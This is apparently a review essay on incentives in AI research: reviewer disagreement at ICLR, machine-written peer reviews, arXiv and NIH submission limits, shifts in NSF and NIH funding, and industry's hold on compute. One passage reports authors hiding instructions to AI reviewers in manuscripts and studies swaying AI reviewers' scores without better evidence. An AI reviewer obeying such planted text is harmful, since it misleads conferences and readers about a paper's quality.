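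No other conference in the field has run such an experiment on this scale, so Huang estimated the disagreement at ICLR from its public scores. The estimates were 20 to 25 per cent from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. The method probably underestimates disagreement slightly, since it gave 21.9 per cent when tested against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the comparable figure was 26.6 per cent.

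Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers agreed less each year in their first scores, which they give before authors reply. The estimated correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The team then simulated each conference with reviewers who agree to that extent, accepting the top 32 per cent of papers by average score.

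| Simulated conference | Accepted papers that new reviewers would accept again | Risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2023 | 56% | 13% |
| ICLR 2025 | 54% | 16% |
| ICLR 2026 | 52% | 17% |
| ICLR 2027 | 47% | 25% |

"Top tenth" refers to the average verdict that many independent reviewers would reach, and they could all be wrong. Most of the sudden drop in 2027 came from how ICLR ran its review process. Reviewers had four possible ratings instead of six, and each paper had received about three reviews instead of four when Arbuzov and colleagues collected their data.

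The slower decline before that came from papers' scores moving closer together between 2023 and 2025, while reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. Ratings of "clear accept" fell from 12.0 to 7.8 per cent of the total, and by 2025 six in ten ratings were marginal, either just below or just above the acceptance threshold. An influx of middling papers would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers growing reluctant to give high ratings, and Arbuzov and colleagues cannot tell which happened.

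Huang used final scores, and Arbuzov and colleagues find no trend in those either. After authors reply, reviewers' ratings often move closer together, mostly because reviewers raise them. In 2025 they raised 30 per cent of ratings and lowered 1.5 per cent. But more agreement within a committee does not make its decision depend less on who its members are. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during discussion.

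In these simulations, a paper in the top tenth at ICLR 2027 had a 75 per cent chance of acceptance, and a paper right at the cut-off had about 40 per cent. Two borderline papers would therefore bring about 0.8 acceptances on average, slightly more than the 0.75 from one excellent paper. An author who needs more than twice as long to write an excellent paper as a borderline one would get more acceptances, on average, by writing borderline papers.

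### Overloaded reviewers and machine-written reviews

By early November 2026, ICLR 2027 had 125,048 reviews of 40,458 papers. The number of papers was well below the 60,000 submissions once forecast, but more than twice the number reviewed the year before. If each review takes three hours, as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, reviewers spent 188 working years on this first round.

Some reviewers have used language models to write their reviews. For ICLR 2026, organisers assigned each reviewer five papers and gave them two weeks to review them. After a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University became suspicious of the reviews a paper had received, the company behind the Pangram detector analysed all 75,800 reviews. It classed about 16,000 (21 per cent) as fully machine-written and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*.

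False alarms cannot explain a figure that high, because Pangram also tested more than 10,000 reviews from the 2022 conference, before ChatGPT, and classed none as fully machine-written. As with papers, though, a detector cannot show whether the reasoning came from the reviewer or the model.

The fully machine-written reviews gave an average score of 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human ones. The gap is small, and the two sets of reviews may cover different papers. But if models do give higher scores, an author's chances of acceptance depend partly on whether the reviewer used one. ICLR asked authors to look for further evidence, such as false claims, before reporting a review, but as Plagiarism Today points out, authors have little reason to report a reviewer who liked their paper.

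### What changes when papers become cheap?

While writing the March 2026 essay, Raffel had Google's Gemini Flash 3 write, debug and launch a set of experiments. This took fifteen minutes and cost less than a dollar, while Raffel or a student would have needed a day or two. Raffel expected such tools to greatly reduce the effort needed to produce "messy middle" papers, which are mediocre but have a decent chance of acceptance.

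Speeding up routine work can make thin papers more attractive, even though thorough papers get faster too. To extend the invented example, suppose the thorough paper takes twelve months, including three of routine coding and writing, while a thin paper takes three months, including two of routine work. If a language model halves the routine work, the thorough paper takes 10.5 months and the thin one takes two. In a year, a researcher could then write 1.14 thorough papers and have 0.57 accepted in the first round, or write six thin ones and have 1.5 accepted. Thin papers would bring 2.6 times as many acceptances as thorough ones, up from twice as many. This advantage would shrink if models mainly sped up the difficult part of research.

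Raffel predicted that conferences would see a dramatic jump in mediocre submissions within about a year. ICLR 2027 had about 14,000 more papers than its earlier growth would have produced, which fits the prediction. But Arbuzov and colleagues say their data don't test whether AI writing caused the jump. The corrected estimates of how much language models raise a researcher's output are also far too small to explain a doubling of submissions.

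Reviewers can also no longer rely on polished prose as a sign of careful work, as Kusumegi and colleagues found. De Vaan, one of that study's researchers, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators therefore face more papers, and also weaker papers that look good on the surface.

Conferences could respond by automating review as well, and AAAI has already run a large trial. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with one another more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. Agreement alone is a poor test of a reviewer, because committees that accepted the longest papers would agree perfectly. Predictable reviewers are also easier to exploit. An author with access to the same model can keep redrafting until the score rises, without running another experiment.

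Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on the use of AI in writing and reviewing papers. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in public manuscripts. In controlled studies, researchers have also changed AI reviewers' judgments of papers without improving the evidence in them. Conferences have responded with detectors and new rules. Wang and colleagues found good evidence for these developments, but much less on whether authors then adapt to the rules, or whether the resulting papers and reviews damage later research. They conclude that trustworthy evaluation is now the main limit, since models can produce papers and reviews quickly but checking evidence still takes a lot of work.

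Raffel hopes for a better use of the same tools, which could attempt checks that reviewers rarely have time for, such as repeating an experiment, verifying every step of a proof or searching for missing baselines. In the reproduction trials described earlier, however, agents often failed even when they had a paper's code, data and trained model. An agent's report could still help a human reviewer decide what to check.

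### Is AI to blame, or the reward system?

Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, emphasises the harm AI does. In *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), a July editorial subtitled "Slower, worse, and more expensive", Thorp argues that journals need more human labour because submissions are rising and more of them contain AI-generated errors. Software can flag a false reference or a manipulated image, but a person must then interpret the report and take it up with the authors. In a separate blog post, *Hating and loving AI in 2026*, Thorp complains mostly that the checking tools save no money, although they do improve the journal's papers.

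Peiris thinks scientists had been producing incremental and badly checked papers for decades before language models, because their profession rewarded volume, and that the models make the consequences harder to ignore. Peiris considers choosing important problems and learning which papers not to write the hardest part of science, and a tool that speeds up execution does not help with that. Peiris accepts that some incremental work is a natural part of learning, but objects to rewarding volume long after that stage. Peiris also sees a serious new danger in systems that design, run and write up research with minimal human oversight.

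Zhao Bin of Fudan University replied to Thorp in Huxiu's *批驳Science主编最近对AI认识的10个角度* (2026), blaming "publish or perish". Zhao argues that a new master's student who must publish within two years uses AI to survive. Zhao also complains that Thorp's editorial gives no figures on rejections or staff time, and that it includes publishers' extra costs but not the labour AI saves elsewhere in science. Both complaints are fair, though Thorp has direct knowledge of the costs at *Science*.

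The two diagnoses are compatible, because one is about why researchers write thin papers and the other is about how much effort it takes to write and check them. In the invented example, thin papers led by 2 to 1 before any language model appeared, and the lead grew when routine work took less effort. The rapid growth of NeurIPS before ChatGPT also supports Peiris's view that the pressure is old.

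Two experiments measured the noise in review directly, but it is harder to establish how far researchers respond to this pressure. According to Gault (2026) at the news site 404 Media, arXiv reports more papers of narrow scope and more "salami" papers, in which researchers split one study into several articles, but it gives no counts of either. Arbuzov and colleagues believe that papers rejected by bad luck are resubmitted and add to the number of submissions, but they say they cannot show this because public scores do not record where a paper goes next.

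### arXiv's restrictions

arXiv tightened its rules four times in about a year. In late 2025 it stopped accepting surveys and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. The Decoder notes that these had never been an official content type and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The rule does not touch thin research papers. In January 2026 arXiv began to require that new authors find an existing author to endorse them, where an academic email address had previously been enough.

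In May arXiv announced one-year suspensions for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that do not exist or a model's leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Suspended authors may have to produce peer-reviewed papers, typically three, before arXiv lifts all restrictions. Research-integrity experts welcomed the policy in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools are useful only briefly because both AI and its users adapt. The penalty is also for carelessness, so an author who checks the references can still post a trivial paper.

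Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers per calendar month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation, and reports that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit applies to the submitter, not the co-authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting.

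Submissions then rose to a record in October, Times Higher Education reports. The total was 4 per cent higher than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by only about 1 per cent. One month is too short to judge the policy, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But the policy probably cannot do much about the incentive for thin papers, because a limit of two a month still allows 24 a year, and the researcher in the invented example gains by writing four. ICLR's 2027 limit of twenty submissions per author is also far above four.

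Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit penalizes authors who aren't to blame. arXiv attributes the problem to a relatively small share of authors, yet the rule applies to everyone, including a laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work. Rejected submissions count towards the limit, which discourages authors from submitting unusual work. Avasthi also defends small papers, because a negative result or a single figure with its data can help someone in another laboratory. Avasthi would give faster treatment to papers that link their claims to data, code and a record of what AI tools did. These records would expose fabricated work, but not pointless experiments that an AI agent had actually run.

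Mark Hahnel, of the research repository Figshare, makes a broader case against rationing in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026). If output grew from 1,000 papers with 100 useful contributions to 100,000 papers with 1,000, the useful share would fall from 10 to 1 per cent, but science would have ten times as many useful results. They would be harder to find, because a random 100 papers would include about one useful paper instead of ten. Hahnel accepts this and calls an unchecked paper a request for work, because its author gets the benefit of making a claim while other people have to assess it. Open publishing on this scale can therefore succeed only if checking papers becomes easy too.

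### Changing what earns an acceptance

Raffel proposes that researchers expect more from each paper. If agents let a team test many ideas in the time it used to take to test one, the team can drop the mediocre results and publish only a substantial one. This would work if everyone did it, but a researcher who does it alone may end up with fewer papers than competitors. Resubmission is another obstacle, because it can favour thin papers even when reviewers are stricter. Suppose reviewers cut the acceptance rate of thin papers in the example from 25 to 10 per cent and still accept half the thorough ones. In the first round, four thin papers would average 0.4 acceptances, compared with 0.5 for one thorough paper. If rejected papers are resubmitted, after three rounds the thin papers would average about 1.1 acceptances, compared with about 0.9 for the thorough one.

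More reviewing would take a lot of work and reduce the noise only slightly. If ICLR 2027 went back to about four reviews per paper, as in 2026, reviewing would take roughly 50 extra working years. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, this would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32 per cent from 58.5 to only 60.8 per cent.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose judging papers in stages instead. Software would first check each paper's form and basic soundness. Submitting authors would then rank short summaries of other people's papers, with twenty readers for each, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. In a simulation with reviews as noisy as ICLR 2027's, this method found 76 per cent of the best quarter of papers, compared with 57 per cent for three full reviews each, and took less than half as much time as the real first round. The comparison makes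 the strong assumption that an author who reads a short summary judges about as well as a reviewer who reads the whole paper. The method might also favour safe work that is easy to summarise. A conference could test both concerns by running the method alongside ordinary review.

Peiris asks employers to stop rewarding volume when they hire and promote, which is the only one of these remedies that addresses why researchers write thin papers. Considering only a candidate's best paper would not be enough if the committee judged it only by whether a conference had accepted it. In the first round of the example, a researcher with four thin papers has a 68 per cent chance of at least one acceptance, against 50 per cent for a researcher with one thorough paper. Committees would have to read the papers themselves, which takes expert time that conferences are already short of.

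## How do grants, company money and computing power steer the research?

Government grants pay for much of the academic research on AI, and companies build nearly all the leading models. Both grants and company money can make a topic popular for reasons other than its merit. The worry about grants is that they create a cycle in which an agency calls for work on AI, researchers recast their projects to fit, students and jobs follow the money, and the resulting papers help to justify the next call. Figures from 2025 and 2026 support parts of this account, but government priorities explain some of it better than papers do.

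### AI's share of a shrinking budget

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main US funder of university research outside medicine. The table compares its regular annual budget with the part it labels as AI. The 2024 AI figure comes from NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*, and the other figures come from the *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026).

| Fiscal year | NSF budget ($ million) | AI ($ million) | AI's share |
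|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9,060 | 636 | 7.0% |
| 2025 | 8,826 | 965 | 10.9% |
| 2027 (requested) | 3,963 | 655 | 16.5% |

AI funding from the US National Science Foundation grew by 52 per cent between 2024 and 2025, although the agency may also have changed what it counts as AI. For 2027, the Trump administration wants to cut that funding by 32 per cent and the rest of the agency's funding by 58 per cent, so researchers who can describe a project as AI have a good reason to do so.

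The 2027 figures are only a request. Congress rejected a similar request for 2026 and gave NSF $8.75 billion (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*). That request would also have protected AI, keeping AI and quantum research at the previous year's level while cutting NSF as a whole by 55.8 per cent (Axios, 2025, *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies*).

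Explicit calls for AI were uncommon across the US government before 2025. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched 40,514 funding notices from 2009 to 2024 and identified only 407 grants that fund AI and encourage grantees to use it. Some programmes emphasised AI more. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examined 16 years of US military calls for basic research and found that they increasingly presented AI as a necessary part of other fields, or even as their ultimate goal, especially after 2021.

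*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) classed 15.9 per cent of the 58,746 projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded in fiscal 2025 as involving AI. These projects received an average of $675,129 each, 13.4 per cent more than other projects. The evidence doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that NIH supports AI "preferentially". Projects that combine large datasets may simply cost more, and a study of funded projects alone can't show whether an AI proposal has a better chance of being funded.

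### Do applicants change their proposals to fit?

Researchers need to see rejected proposals to find out whether applicants adapt, but agencies keep those confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal, funded or rejected, that two large US universities submitted to the NSF and NIH from 2021 to 2025. They also analysed the public summaries of all NSF and NIH awards from the same period.

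They estimated the share of machine-written sentences in each summary by comparing word frequencies, much as Kusumegi's team did for preprints. Then they measured how much each summary differed in meaning from everything the same agency had funded the year before, and ranked the summaries by that difference. A summary at the 50th percentile is more distinctive than half of the others that year.

Grant summaries with more machine-written text were less distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of language model use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The comparison is between proposals by the same investigator, so the drop doesn't merely reflect conventional scientists using language models more.

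To test whether language models make summaries sound alike without changing the research, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite summaries from 2021. The rewritten versions were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals, so the difference probably lies in the projects themselves. Language models may suggest safer ideas, or investigators may use them more often when writing a safe proposal. Qian and colleagues could not distinguish these explanations. They also did not examine AI as a topic, so a cancer proposal that becomes more like other cancer proposals counts the same as one that adds a neural network to please the agency.

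At NIH, proposals with high use of language models were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded. If the usual chance is 20 per cent, that is a fifth more grants for the same number of applications. There was no such link at NSF. Funded NIH projects with high use produced about 5 per cent more papers in their first year or two, but no clear increase in highly cited ones. These links don't prove that the models helped, because investigators may use them to polish a favourite proposal that they also plan more carefully.

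*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) covers more funders but only successful applications. Naser searched 221,425 award summaries for 68 words and phrases that language models overuse. After ChatGPT appeared, their frequency rose by 52 per cent at NSF, 27 per cent at NIH and 54 per cent at UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. The absolute change is small. NSF's average rose from about 0.8 to 1.25 of these terms per 300-word summary, or roughly one extra term in every two or three summaries.

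A few heavy users could account for much of that rise. Naser estimates that at least 4 to 8 per cent of NSF summaries since ChatGPT's release have more of these words than earlier writing habits would explain, compared with 3 to 7 per cent in Britain and 1 to 4 per cent at NIH. Their frequency has recently fallen at NSF and in Britain but is still rising at NIH. Naser warns that the fall may not mean fewer applicants use the models, since newer models may avoid the telltale words and writers may have learned to remove them.

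Polished prose has already become a poor guide to the quality of papers. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) predicts that the same will happen with grant applications, leading to an arms race because reviewers will keep rewarding polish. It acknowledges that language models help people who write less well in English, but warns that they may favour approaches with many written precedents. The paper is a practitioner's opinion, though Qian's findings on distinctiveness are consistent with it.

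### Forty applications in one round

In July 2025 NIH announced that it would accept no more than six applications per investigator per calendar year. NIH (2025) explained that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round, which could unfairly strain the review process. It also said that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas.

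An investigator can win more grants by submitting many poor applications than by submitting a few careful ones. For example, six careful applications, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, will win 1.2 grants on average. Forty hasty ones with a 5 per cent chance each will win two, and reviewers will have to read nearly seven times as many applications. NIH's limit on applications per investigator removes this advantage, but it doesn't stop a larger number of people from each submitting a few more, and NIH expected it to affect relatively few investigators.

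NIH's ban on applications developed by AI will be harder to enforce, because the detection software the agency plans to use cannot show who had the idea behind an application or a paper.

NSF grants have become harder to win mainly because the agency is making fewer awards, not because of machine-written applications. NSF evaluated about 40,000 proposals in fiscal 2024 and puts the 2025 total at 43,532, about 9 per cent more. Over the same period, the number of awards fell by 21 per cent to 8,377, according to AIMBE (2026), a biomedical engineering association that campaigns for NSF funding. The success rate fell from roughly 27 per cent to 19 per cent. If NSF had made as many awards as in 2024, the extra proposals would have lowered the rate only to about 24 per cent.

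NIH's success rates fell for similar reasons. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the rate dropped from 27 to 20 per cent for established investigators and from 26 to 19 per cent for those within ten years of finishing their degrees. More people applied, and the government told NIH to pay for multiyear grants up front. A five-year grant of $500,000 a year then takes $2.5 million from the first year's budget instead of $500,000, which leaves less for other applicants.

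Zhang reports that by early September 2026 NSF had issued over 40 per cent fewer research grants than in recent years, and that astronomy grants were down by half. NSF expects that it would fund only 8 per cent of proposals under the 2027 budget request. When so few succeed, applicants have more reason to propose work close to what the agency recently funded or says it wants, whether or not they use a language model.

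### Students follow, but who leads?

The clearest evidence that students choose fields that have funding comes from NSF's graduate fellowships, which cover tuition and a $37,000 annual stipend for three years. NSF usually awards about 2,000. According to Scientific American, it halved that number in April 2025 and added 500 months later, mostly in areas where the administration wants the United States to lead, including AI and quantum science. The American Institute of Physics cites an analysis by two observers that also found the 2025 awards heavily favoured AI, machine learning and quantum research. In 2026 NSF returned dozens of applications without review, many of them in the life sciences.

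A student who wins one of these fellowships will probably spend years in the field and may later apply for grants there. But in this case the government moved the money directly, without waiting for a wave of AI papers.

Papers also play a small part in how NSF publicly justifies its AI budget. In its 2027 request, NSF appeals to national leadership, a presidential executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan. It also credits its past grants with "setting the stage for today's AI revolution", and AIMBE's campaign material names ChatGPT among the technologies that NSF money made possible. Successful products are a better argument than a count of papers, but they give little guidance on which AI projects deserve money next. The last link in the cycle, from papers to new calls, therefore has the least evidence, though papers may still influence the officials and advisers who draft the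 calls.

### Fashion or merit?

No published study appears to separate fashion from merit in grant decisions. An agency that funds more AI may be following a trend, or it may have noticed that the methods work. Qian and colleagues come closest because they could see rejected proposals, but they had no independent measure of each proposal's quality. They therefore could not tell whether a proposal that resembled recent awards was unoriginal or built sensibly on a promising line of research.

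An agency could get better evidence by giving one panel proposals that use AI methods, giving another panel the same proposals with equally suitable older methods, and comparing the scores. Agencies could also fund some borderline proposals at random and follow the results for several years, although a fashionable project may attract citations for the same reason it attracted the grant.

NSF plans an office for this kind of research on research. One of its ideas would address conformity by giving a reviewer a "golden ticket" to fund a proposal even if every other reviewer objected. This would help unusual projects that one expert loves and four dislike, which lose when scores are averaged. But a reviewer could also use the ticket to fund a personal enthusiasm, so NSF would need to compare the results with those of ordinary grants.

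### Companies build the models, universities write the papers

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies made 87, companies and universities jointly made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI made the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba with 11. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for their performance, so the list favours expensive systems and leaves out most of the small models that academics train.

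Universities cannot afford to compete at this scale. NSF's average research grant in 2025 was worth about $192,400 a year for three years, or roughly $577,000 in all. Spending all of it on renting H100s, a widely used AI chip, would leave nothing to pay a student. At $2 an hour per chip and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the grant would buy about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022 and about 1/1,200 of what xAI used for Grok 4.

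Many researchers have moved to industry, where the computers are. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Meanwhile, Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year.

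Yet universities still produced 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024, compared with 11.5 per cent from industry. Among each year's 100 most cited AI papers, the number from industry alone fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies may now publish less of their important work, but they still contribute to highly cited papers. Google appears on seven of the top 100 for 2024, one more than the six from industry alone, so it must have written at least one with a partner outside industry.

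Companies also influence what academics study. *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, a 2020 study by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, analysed AI preprints on arXiv and found that the diversity of topics had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research but more influential, and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute. This focus has since produced far more capable models, so it was not obviously a mistake, though nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same money.

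*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) found that the share of AI papers acknowledging industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures exclude papers by company employees that mention no grant. Papers funded by the largest technology companies received more citations, but they were more inward-looking and relied more heavily on recent work. The extra citations may partly reflect companies choosing to fund groups that were already successful. The data end in the year ChatGPT appeared, so they do not cover the boom that followed.

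### Does commercial success slow deeper breakthroughs?

In January 2026, Albergotti suggested in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that the success of generative AI might delay whatever comes after it. This is the journalist's own conclusion from an interview with Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind.

Hassabis said that companies now have to "balance serving with training", because chips used to answer users' questions can't also be used to train new models. Parts are scarce too: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow." Commercial pressure also keeps laboratories from sharing some of their research as openly as before, which he called a shame but understandable. He said the delay "may be a good thing", since society has a lot to think through before AI reaches human level. A few weeks later he predicted "a kind of new golden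 era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, as quoted by Fortune (2026).

Users and research compete for a company's chips, but this need not reduce the compute available for research. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. If a company that splits its chips evenly between users and research grew at that rate, it would have less compute for research a year later only if users took more than 85 per cent of the new total. A company that cannot get enough memory chips will grow more slowly and face a sharper trade-off.

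Secrecy is the stronger part of the argument. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their products on it. By 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it fully open for only four. People at leading laboratories told Albergotti that this hardly matters, because staff change companies so often that the research might as well be public. That may be true among companies, but it doesn't help a university if none of those people join it.

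The best reply to Albergotti is that commercial demand paid for the models. No grant agency has offered anything close to the cost of training them. The breakthroughs in mathematics described above came later in 2026 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were all under intense commercial pressure. These results are hard to reconcile with a general slowdown in discovery, although they do not settle Albergotti's narrower point about what will replace the current kind of AI. They also do not weaken Hassabis's complaint about openness, since OpenAI has kept the model behind its October results private.

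Some influential work needs little compute. Nanda's study of addition used a one-layer Transformer. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained the original Transformer on one machine with eight chips. Research on scaling suggests that such work is more feasible for explaining models than for finding methods that help only at large scale.

Open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, narrow the gap further. They let a university study a model without paying to train it. Much of the research described earlier depended on them, including the tests of how models add numbers and the re-tests of small reasoning models. Careful data selection can also help smaller models compete, as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has shown. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has about 1/90 as many parameters as Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several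 benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI.

However, a model's parameters alone do not show what data it was trained on. To find out whether a test question was in the training data, or what would have happened with different data, researchers also need the data and the training code. Most open models come from companies, which can stop releasing them whenever it no longer suits their business.
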